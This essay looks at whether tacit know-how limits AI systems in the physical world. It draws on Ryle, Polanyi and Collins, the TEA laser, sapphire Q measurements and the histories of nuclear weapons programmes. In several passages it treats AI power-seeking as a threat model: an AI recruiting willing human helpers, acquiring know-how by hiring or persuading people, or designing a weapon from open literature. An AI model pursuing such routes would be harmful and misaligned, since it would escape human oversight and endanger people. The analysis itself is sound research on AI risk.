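# Tacit knowledge and uncodified know-how as a barrier to AI acting in the world

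## What tacit knowledge is and how it could limit AI

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. A baker's feel for dough is tacit, and so is a maintenance crew's habit of treating one unreliable pump differently from the rest. Explicit knowledge is written down or otherwise recorded, so others can learn it without meeting the person who recorded it. Philosophers and sociologists have argued about the boundary between the two since the 1940s. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because the most capable AI systems learned most of what they can do from recorded material, and much of what people need to know to run a laboratory or a shipyard may never have been recorded.

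By December 2026 AI systems had proved famous theorems and were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, while people still did most of the world's physical work. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes a year of extraordinary progress in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, but a surprisingly modest effect outside those fields. Newman (2026) writes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that nearly all the visible progress is in work a person can do on a computer. When he wrote in September, physical AI was still mostly limited to test facilities and demonstration videos, and there was no robot the public could try as it had tried ChatGPT.

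The same divide appears in official statistics. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics now grades occupations by their exposure to AI. A low grade means that a job's tasks do not closely match what current systems can do. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* that plumbers come near the bottom of several exposure rankings. US projections show growing demand for electricians, home care aides and cooks through 2035.

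None of this proves that missing knowledge holds the machines back. Newman lists hardware as the first obstacle. A human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom and some 17,000 touch sensors, and no robot hand yet matches its mix of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Plumbers' low exposure to AI may reflect the difficulty of building a good robot hand as much as what plumbers know. Lee also finds that AI has not come close to transforming the work of lawyers and architects, which requires no robot. So the claim that tacit knowledge is a barrier needs careful wording, starting with a definition of the term.

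### Knowing how and knowing that

Most later writers start from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how, which is the ability to do something, and knowing that, which is the possession of truths. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) attacked the view that acting intelligently means first consulting the right propositions and then carrying them out. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and recites them on demand, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about how to apply the first ones would not help, since he would have to apply that one well too, and so on without end. At some point he must be able to apply a maxim without consulting another. In a later line quoted in the Stanford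 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Ryle wrote, "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated," meaning that a person can learn a fact in a moment but learns how to do something gradually.

Ryle held that someone could always, at least in principle, explain why a skilled performer tends to succeed. But he argued that a person can have this explanation and still lack the skill, so even a complete manual would not by itself make its reader skilled.

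Some philosophers, known as intellectualists, treat knowing how as one kind of knowing facts. The usual counterexample is a swimming lesson in which an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully says that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil now knows a fact about how to swim but may still be unable to do it. Many intellectualists answer that the pupil has to grasp the fact in a distinctively practical way. On either view, hearing the fact is not enough to make the pupil able to swim, and the argument about AI depends only on that. Norström (2015), in *Knowing how, knowing that, knowing technology*, defends keeping the two kinds of knowledge apart when discussing technology, partly because one leading intellectualist account has great difficulty explaining how people learn technical skills through training.

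Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, studied what skilled people cannot say about their own skill. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." His everyday example was a cyclist, who may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or a mistaken one, and still ride well. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explained that the rider relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole. If she could fix her attention entirely on those acts, she would be unable to keep riding. Teaching helps, but instructions always leave out something the teacher cannot say, which the pupil has to discover by trying.

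Polanyi also knew the physics. To correct a tilt at angle α while moving at speed v, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius r follows

r ∝ v²/α

A cyclist who doubles their speed at the same tilt must follow a curve four times as wide, but nobody rides by working this out. The sociologist Harry Collins remarked that a robot with faster reactions might do so, and concluded that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* examines this passage and objects that a robot's abilities cannot change what a human cyclist knows, and that Collins has shifted from the rider's knowledge to the nature of the task. The objection looks right as philosophy, but the task is what matters for the question about AI. If a machine can balance by formula, it makes no difference that people cannot, and a human expert's inability to explain a skill is weak evidence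 about whether a machine could perform it.

### Collins's three kinds

Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that he came to study tacit knowledge by watching scientists fail to build a new kind of laser from journal articles. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why nobody has written it down.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls it tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not mention something because they don't realise the learner lacks it. A machine could have this kind of knowledge as soon as somebody wrote it down or answered the right question, but it is hard to know which question to ask. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, objects that this is not tacit knowledge,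 since the expert knows it explicitly and the learner is simply ignorant of it. That is a reasonable objection to the term, but someone building an AI system from documents alone would still lack the knowledge.

Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body, such as balance or a steady hand. Collins thinks that science could in principle spell it out, but that people cannot use the result because their brains and muscles are too slow. A machine would need a body with suitable sensors and motors, and either a formula or a great deal of practice. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) disagrees with Collins, arguing that the skill cannot be written down even in principle because the variables in a skilled movement continuously affect one another. If that is correct, a machine could not get the skill from written instructions, but it could still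 learn through practice, because a trained neural network can carry a pattern that nobody can state. The paper's title attributes such capabilities to language models.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people gain it only by taking part. In an article excerpted by the blog Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins says that balancing on a bicycle is somatic, but riding one in traffic draws on collective knowledge. The cyclist has to read what other road users intend and what they expect of her, and those conventions differ from place to place. Collins also gives the example of language, where no individual decides what counts as correct usage and usage keeps changing. To acquire this knowledge, a machine would have to join the community or go through something equivalent to an upbringing in it. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) allows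 that language models might one day manage this, if they came to understand speech and recognise objects well enough. Taber sees less of an obstacle, arguing that if people can pick up the cues that tell them how to behave, someone could in principle identify those cues and program them.

Collins also holds that long immersion in a group's talk can replace much of the hands-on experience, which seems promising for a system trained on language. But the most important talk at the frontier of a science is spoken within small closed groups, and Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that language models do not have access to it. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that such models can hold tacit knowledge in some sense. Whether they already do is a separate dispute from whether they hold the kinds that physical work requires.

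The three kinds usually occur together, and Collins stresses that they feel alike to a learner who lacks them. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but judging how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable depends on the people who will eat it. Because the kinds are mixed, a team's failure to reproduce something from documents is not enough alone to determine whether the team needed one more sentence from an expert or several years of working with one.

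### The argument about AI

The case for tacit knowledge as a limit on AI comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Power in the physical world, meaning the ability to make, repair, grow and operate things, requires know-how as well as facts and theories.
2. Much of that know-how is absent from the text on which AI systems learn.
3. Acquiring it takes contact with people who have it, practice with real materials and equipment, and time.
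4. Therefore intelligence alone does not quickly give physical power.

The first premise is hard to deny, but it leaves open whether a machine needs the same know-how as a person. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster, because he thought grandmasters take in the whole board in a way that nobody can fully explain. According to Collins, computers won by calculating only a little further ahead than they already could, which surprised everyone. Dreyfus's forecast was wrong, even though he may have described human players correctly. But chess has fixed and complete rules and shipyard work does not, so the chess result is only limited evidence about whether machines could do that work without human know-how.

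How much know-how is missing from text will vary by field. Collins and Thorne observe that as a science matures, its practitioners write down some of what was tacit, though never all of it. Factories also keep records other than text, such as sensor logs and machine settings, and workers can wear cameras. Each of these weakens the second premise a little, because it captures some know-how without anyone having to explain it.

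The argument depends mostly on the third premise, especially the word "time". Some of the delay occurs because people tire, forget and change jobs. The rest comes from physical processes, such as cells dividing and castings cooling. A faster thinker would reduce the delay caused by human limits. It might also need fewer experimental rounds, a round being one cycle of trying something physically, measuring the result and choosing what to try next. But thinking faster would not shorten the physical processes within each round, such as a three-week cell culture.

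Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion covers only what an AI system can do with intelligence alone. It could still offer little protection against a system that also has money and willing human helpers.

### A lasting block or a delay

People who call tacit knowledge a barrier to AI can mean two things. The strong claim is that machines will never acquire some of the know-how behind physical power, however capable they become. The weak claim is that machines can acquire all of it, but only as fast as contact, practice and physical testing allow. In that case tacit knowledge only delays AI, and someone could estimate the delay in months or in numbers of attempts.

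Collins, the best-known source for the strong reading, says that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He says they cannot do this for collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", meaning that no series of small steps from present understanding leads there, though he adds that some genius may explain it tomorrow. He would therefore support the strong reading only for collective knowledge. It is not obvious how much physical power depends on that kind of knowledge. A community decides whether bread is good enough, but it does not decide whether a rocket reaches orbit, although the engineers who build the rocket surely rely on shared habits of judgement about which test results to worry about.

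Evidence could separate the two readings. If the barrier is a delay, outsiders who keep trying should eventually succeed, sooner with help from insiders, and machines should keep improving with practice. If the barrier is lasting, outsiders who have no contact with insiders should never succeed, however often they try, and machines should level off below competent humans and stay there. One failed project fits both readings, since projects often stop because money or patience runs out. The strong reading is also hard to establish, because no number of failures can prove that machines will never succeed at a task, and a single success refutes the reading for that task.

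Nearly all the historical evidence concerns people, and it misleads in both directions about machines. It may understate the barrier because, unlike a machine, a human newcomer has the same kind of body as the expert and much of the same upbringing. It may also overstate the barrier, because each person has to learn a skill separately, while engineers can copy what one robot has learned to every other robot of the same design.

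### Four routes to missing know-how

An AI system could acquire missing know-how, or get its benefits, in four ways. One is for someone to write the knowledge down. Experts can do this for relational tacit knowledge, and AI may now help with what they struggle to articulate. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using language models to find the patterns behind experts' decisions and turn them into concrete steps that novices can follow. This approach works from what experts did, so they don't have to explain their decisions, but it requires some record of those decisions.

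Another way to learn a skill is to watch others do it. This provides information that no manual contains, but the observer still has to find the movements that will produce the same result, which is the gap Polanyi described. Video, for example, shows where a hand went but reveals little about how hard it pressed.

Tacit knowledge can also take years of practice to acquire. Polanyi noted that a taxonomist needs many years of it to become expert at classing new insects. Machines can sometimes practise much faster. Collins mentions game-playing systems that go from nothing to unbeatable in a day or two by playing millions of games against themselves. Physical practice is hard to speed up this way unless a simulation is close enough to the real thing. Lee reports that the robotics company Figure gathered years' worth of simulated walking in a few hours and that its real robot then walked without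 adjustment, though the method works less well for many other tasks.

The last route is to hire, instruct or persuade people who already have the know-how. Edgar Whitley of the London School of Economics drew a similar lesson for business from Collins, that a firm that wants to profit from another firm's ideas needs long-term access to its people as well as its plans. An AI system that took this route would not need to acquire the knowledge itself. The route would work even if the strong reading is correct, because the people would bring their collective knowledge with them. But the system would still have to find such people and get them to agree to help.

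## Building a laser from published papers

The TEA laser, which drew Collins to the subject, is still the standard example of know-how that people could not get from documents. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the skill of building it spread from a Canadian defence laboratory to Britain. The case is useful because nobody could mistake failure for success. Collins told Physics Today that a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, while some builders had a device that looked just like it but produced no beam.

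### The device and the people who copied it

TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". In this kind of laser, an electric discharge through carbon dioxide powers the beam. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power by raising the gas pressure, but above a few thousandths of an atmosphere the discharge tends to collapse into a spark-like arc. Nobody else had got past about half an atmosphere when the Canadians announced their laser in early 1970. They used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent the current across the tube instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. Their first version had run in 1968, but the design stayed secret for two years.

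The equipment was fairly ordinary and cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later those of five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned by visiting and telephoning a laboratory that had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with it. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

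In an interview published as *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins 2018), Collins called this "a very clean result". The result is clean only in the sense that nobody in the group succeeded without contact. Many attempts failed even after a visit, and the builders had to go back with more questions.

### What the builders did not know

The laser worked only if one wire was short enough. The wire connected a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode, and a circuit diagram shows that connection but not how long it should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a wire up to the electrode. A wire that long had too much inductance, or resistance to a sudden change in current, for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode, because that was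 what they had seen. In the early days, some of them did not know why it helped.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* describes a scientist with a working laser who had surprising difficulty building another, although he had explicit instructions. This could happen because a builder who has copied a short wire without knowing that its length matters has no reason to keep it short if he rearranges the parts. Another British group built what it took to be an exact copy of somebody else's working laser, could not find out why it failed, and gave up.

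*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that if nobody knew the wire mattered, nobody had any knowledge of it, tacit or otherwise. If so, questioning the expert would have been useless, and a newcomer could have learned about the wire only by studying the apparatus.

Experts could also be wrong about what was essential. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A laboratory that tried this found the machining impossible. Electrodes filed roughly to shape had worked at another British laboratory, and lengths of aluminium banister rail had worked at an American one. Collins estimates that if the British laboratories had talked to each other, they could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this part.

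### Measuring the Q of sapphire

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a similar impasse over a measurement. The quality factor, or Q, of a material indicates how slowly it loses energy when it vibrates:

Q = 2π × (energy stored) / (energy lost per cycle)

A bell with a high Q rings for a long time. For an object vibrating f times a second, the amplitude halves in a time

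t = Q ln 2 / (πf)

For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, although groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried. The small crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At the Moscow value, a vibration would take about 37 minutes to fall to half its amplitude, compared with less than five minutes at the best Western value. Physicists wanted a high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors to reduce noise. Some in the West doubted the Russian results, and they could not rule out that Moscow had special crystals developed for military use.

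To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field and uses a laser to track how the ringing decays. Leftover air, a loose clamp and friction against the thread all drain energy and lower the reading, while a falsely high reading is much harder to get.

In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it over three weeks without getting a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another crystal. After they had spent 90 hours in the laboratory in a week, the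 group measured a Q above 10⁸, the first in the West. A crystal grown in America gave a similar result, so the high Q did not depend on Russian sapphire. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

### Five reasons why knowledge fails to pass

Collins uses the sapphire case to give five reasons why one laboratory may be unable to learn from another's publications. These reasons do not line up with his later division into relational, somatic and collective knowledge.

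The simplest reason know-how is missing from papers is concealment. Experts may want to keep the tricks of their trade to themselves, or a journal may have no room for them. The Glasgow group pumped out the chamber for two and a half hours before every run. Checkhov took half as long, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for everything except the final measurement, but scientists rarely report the vacuum in their trial runs. Some of the laser builders deliberately concealed things by answering a visitor's questions but volunteering nothing. One said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

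Mismatched salience means the expert and the learner pay attention to different things, so the expert doesn't think to mention something and the learner doesn't think to ask about it. The Glasgow group hung its crystals on threads about as long as those planned for a full-scale detector. Checkhov used the shortest thread he could, because a short thread is less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and take energy from it. A book by the Moscow group included a diagram of a very short thread, but a reader could easily have assumed it was not to scale.

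Ostensive knowledge has to be shown, pointed at or felt. The thread needed a film of grease where it touched the crystal. With too little grease the thread would stick and slip, and with too much the crystal would wobble. The Russian book recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, but words can't convey exactly how much to use. One Glasgow physicist judged the amount by looking at the band of grease the thread left on the crystal.

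Collins calls knowledge unrecognised when an expert does something the right way without realising that it matters, and the learner picks up the same habit. The short wire on the laser is an example. With sapphire, Checkhov sometimes greased his thread by running it behind his ear or across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method, then discovered by trial and error that some people's skin grease worked reliably while other people's skin was too dry.

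Finally, Collins calls some knowledge uncognised or uncognisable, such as the ability to form acceptable sentences in one's own language without knowing how. He thinks people acquire this only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. None of it seems to have passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared a broad scientific language.

The visits also gave the Glasgow group confidence that the result was real and a better idea of how hard it was to get. The group used to accept a value once it had come up several times in a morning, whereas Checkhov kept making tiny changes for days before he believed one. Collins suggests that scientists could write some of this down by reporting how many runs a result took at first and how many it takes after practice.

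### How much the two cases prove

Twelve laboratories and one difficult measurement are little evidence for a general claim. Collins admits that the TEA laser was probably unusually suitable for his argument, because it was new and much of the relevant skill went into visible objects. He found the British laboratories by asking each one for the names of others, which could have missed someone working alone who had built the laser from journal articles. But he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, and found no such builder.

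A bigger problem is that the early articles on the laser served mainly to establish who had built it first. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that people never published enough for anyone else to do the same. We can therefore learn little from the failures about what a reader could do with a full account. A later article was much more thorough, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. When Collins wrote, an American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from it. This would have been a fairer test, but the laboratory's members began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins has since classed a lot of what the laser builders had to learn as relational knowledge.

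The sapphire evidence is also mixed. The failure after the 1998 visits was at least partly due to a poor crystal. The visits also made the Glasgow group more willing to persist, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from new skill and how much from extra effort.

Laboratories could also succeed without contact. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser, and Collins mentions this as a sign that others could have reinvented it. In July 1999 an Australian group reported that it had independently reproduced the Russian sapphire result, using tungsten wire. Where contact did help, it worked fairly quickly. The Glasgow group ended an impasse that had lasted two decades after about three weeks of contact, spread over a year. The laser and sapphire cases both look much more like delays than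 lasting blocks.

Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, questions the conclusions Collins draws from some of his examples. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, watched psychologists repeat earlier studies and found that doing so made them think about the role of skill and judgement, and about what should count as the same experiment or the same result. Deciding what counts as the same result is hardly a problem with a laser, which either burns things or doesn't. In a field with no such clear sign of success, trial and error works less well, and an outsider may need insiders even to know whether an attempt has worked.

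### A reader with perfect recall and two cameras

Suppose a reader remembered every published word and had cameras in both laboratories. Perfect recall alone would add little, because the details about the pork fat and the short thread were already in print. The cameras would solve most of the problems caused by concealment and mismatched salience, but only some of those caused by ostensive and unrecognised knowledge.

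Comparing the two recordings would help most with mismatched salience. The reader could notice a shorter thread or a raised capacitor without knowing to ask about it. The comparison would also turn up many differences that didn't matter. A good knowledge of physics would help the reader tell which ones did, as it helped a member of the Canadian laboratory who realised from previous experience that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer.

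The cameras would work against concealment only if the hosts allowed them. Collins suspected that etiquette let visitors to a laser laboratory remember what they saw but not photograph it.

Video would capture only part of the ostensive knowledge. It would show the band of grease, but measuring the clamp's grip would take a force sensor. Video would also capture only part of the unrecognised knowledge. It would show the length of the wire on the laser and Checkhov running a thread behind his ear, but not whose skin had the right grease.

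On Collins's account, cameras would not help with uncognisable knowledge. His example, forming acceptable sentences, now looks weaker because language models can do this after training on recorded text, without the kind of apprenticeship he had in mind.

The reader would still have to test whatever the cameras suggested. Even at Checkhov's faster pace, each sapphire run needed about an hour and a quarter of pumping, and measuring a good crystal then took about 20 minutes. One chamber working around the clock could complete about 15 runs a day, not counting the time needed to hang each crystal.

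## Weapons programmes that had the documents

The first articles on the TEA laser left out so much that their readers' failures are weak evidence of what a full account could have done. Some of the states that built nuclear weapons after 1945 had far better information. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb, and Britain employed scientists who had helped to build it. Both governments also wanted the weapon badly enough to keep going when the work proved hard.

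MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, and that the world could therefore, in a limited sense, lose the ability to make them. They drew on the wartime work at Los Alamos, interviews with weapons designers and the record of later programmes. MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

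### From known physics to a working bomb

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in the spring of 1943, most of the basic physics was already known, and one of the theorists summarised it for the first recruits in five lectures. Eugene Wigner had advised his friend Edward Teller not to join because he thought it would be easy to make a bomb once the nuclear material was available. A plan from the autumn of 1942 provided for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

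Part of this growth came from a decision to process some of the material on site. Much of the rest came from engineering that the physicists had expected to be routine. They had assumed they could get some of the hardware from the armed forces, which made nothing suitable. Even the theory needed a different kind of expertise. Work on one central problem was too formal and mathematical until Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist in fluid flow, arrived. Talking to him reportedly gave the team most of the simple ideas that helped them grasp the problem physically.

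The story shows that known physics was not enough, but not that everything missing was tacit. The staff had to measure some things that nobody had measured, which is ordinary research. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the laboratory may simply have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. They think the history suggests otherwise, but admit that the historians who wrote it were not asking this question.

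### The designers' judgement

They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers there had computer programs of up to a million lines and decades of test results. They were as well placed as anyone to replace tacit knowledge with software, but they insisted that the programs were approximations and that knowing when to trust them took experience. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

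A new weapons designer with a suitable physics background reportedly took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy. Junior staff learned by working beside senior ones, who also reviewed their proposals.

The factories also needed judgement, because no specification was complete enough to guarantee identical products. Workers learned to fill the gaps. When a part had a small scratch or nick, the factory asked the designers whether it mattered. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

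Many of the interviewees had a reason to stress their own judgement: they opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that computers could not replace experience helped their case. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious limitation is that nearly all of the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons with small margins for error, so their testimony is weaker evidence of what a first, cruder weapon requires.

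### Two attempts to copy one bomb

The Soviet programme comes closest to a test of whether documents alone are enough to build a bomb. Nobody from the American project joined it, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed it a diagram and description of the American bomb. The Soviet project's leaders already had their own design but decided a copy would be safer. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people, and officials wanted to know why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. The Soviet Union tested its copy in 1949, four years after receiving the documents, slightly longer than the original project had taken.

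Khariton later said that his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. They would probably have repeated many of them even with perfect instructions, because nobody would rely on stolen papers for such a project without checking them. The documents did save some work, since the Soviet team needed to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory in the hope of avoiding "all the laborious Los Alamos work". But they had not worked on every part of the project, and they often knew what a component should be like without knowing how to make it. A 1944 plan gave Britain's postwar atomic research establishment fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons.

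Britain, which had experienced people, took five years to build a bomb, longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. The experienced people may still have helped, since other differences could explain why Britain was slower. Stalin gave his project the highest priority, while other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff. Britain also had less to spend on nuclear material, and it changed the design for safety reasons instead of copying it exactly.

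The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi. Contact means significant personal contact with a team that had already designed a working bomb.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Contact | Tried to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
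| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Not known | Not known |

China had Soviet advisers for a time, but its scientists remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak".

### Materials, industry or know-how

Every country in the table had to produce its own nuclear material as well as design a weapon, and production usually took far more money and people than design. The workforce building the wartime American reactors peaked at 45,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore accept that nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. The totals in the table reflect construction, budgets and political urgency as well as know-how.

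Livermore's early record helps separate the effect of missing know-how from that of scarce material, because the laboratory could draw on the national stock of material. It opened in September 1952 with access to the written records of Los Alamos, but few of its staff had designed a weapon before and the two laboratories got on badly. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it had no success until March 1955. Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, attributes this partly to missing tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, and experienced designers might also have failed with such unfamiliar designs.

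Pakistan would be a better test if the reports are right. According to press accounts that Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough material for two bombs in 1982, and the gift seems to have done little to speed up the programme. An American official commented that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Both countries kept the details secret, so this is weak evidence.

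Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed from Western companies and searched the open literature thoroughly, but after some fifteen years it had no weapon in 1991. One assessment called its lack of skilled staff its "nuclear Achilles heel". Iraq had also lost a reactor to Israeli bombing in 1981. Lack of know-how was certainly one of its problems, but it had never produced enough fissile material, so even a perfect design team would not have given it a bomb in 1991.

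For the largest programmes, material and industry probably set the pace, and the need for know-how added work at almost every stage. Know-how also affected how quickly the industry could be built, so the two are not fully separate. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, causing more early failures and higher costs. This agrees with the weak reading of the barrier.

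States rarely solved the problem by hiring foreign weapons experts. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful programmes relied almost entirely on their own scientists, many of whom had trained abroad in civilian nuclear laboratories. Five South African laboratory heads, for instance, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. After 1991 Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would move to hostile states, but no such exodus occurred, although Dennis mentions reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet scientist. On the whole, the skills that mattered seem to have been general enough to learn in neighbouring fields and then adapt.

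### Success at the first test

By the mid-1990s, every country that had tested a nuclear device after the United States seemed to have succeeded on its first attempt. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their argument. The British laser builders, by contrast, often failed even after visiting a laboratory with a working laser.

The comparison is not quite fair, because a nuclear test followed years of smaller trials. Material was so expensive that teams spent heavily on testing everything else first, and they failed many times in those component tests. Even so, these countries learned what they needed, mostly without help from anyone who had done it before. Their success contradicts the strong claim that outsiders can never acquire such know-how.

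The hydrogen bomb also spread faster than the tacit-knowledge argument implies. Of the four countries that followed the United States in going from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, three did so in less time than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge mattered less for this step. Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans had doubted for years, must also have helped the later countries.

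### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to learn whether a country could design a nuclear weapon without secret information. National Security Archive (2025) describes the project from declassified papers. The laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them was a weapons designer. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified material.

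The organisers kept the three men apart from the rest of the laboratory and communicated with them only in writing, so that no expert could give something away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". This was a stricter control on tacit knowledge than in any of Collins's laser cases.

Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They could have finished sooner with a simpler weapon, but chose a more demanding one partly because it was a more interesting problem. After their last briefing at Livermore, an experienced designer told them that the design would have worked, with an explosion of about the same order as that of the Hiroshima bomb.

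This is strong evidence that able outsiders could produce a credible design from open sources. The three physicists had advantages over the wartime scientists, since they knew a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of later research. They were also unusually good. James Frank, who edited the project's report, suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory selected its staff strictly and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

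But the three physicists did not have to build anything. Their report assumed that the imaginary country already had factories, laboratories and several hundred paid staff. The wartime project, the Soviet copy and the British copy all had much of their trouble at the building stage. An AI system that had read the open literature would start in roughly the physicists' position, with a better memory and far more computing power. The experiment suggests that it could get a long way on paper, but did not test how long the factories would take.

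### Uninventing a weapon

Know-how that exists only in people can be lost when they die. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this uninvention. Suppose nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for two generations. Libraries would still hold the physics and perhaps the drawings, but the last experienced people would be dead. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to do something close to inventing them again, which would take time and might give other countries a chance to notice.

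They qualify this. The new inventors would know that the task could be done, which nobody knew in 1942. They could also draw on skills from nuclear power and other industries, and might settle for weapons much cruder than those in existing arsenals. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi said that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device put together fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. South Africa had done this to some extent, though American intelligence knew about its programme. Uninvention therefore means making a return to nuclear weapons slower and more visible. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials and institutions.

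Countries can also keep their weapons but accidentally lose the judgement needed to look after them. During a voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958, American staff came to trust their calculations more, especially as senior colleagues left. When testing resumed, one test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons. In 2005 the head of the US nuclear security agency said in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that the designers still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service would all fit in one bus.

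Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has replied that people continually rebuild tacit knowledge in their exchanges with one another, rather than holding a fixed stock that drains away as they retire. If he is right, a laboratory can survive the loss of its veterans as long as others keep working together on closely related problems.

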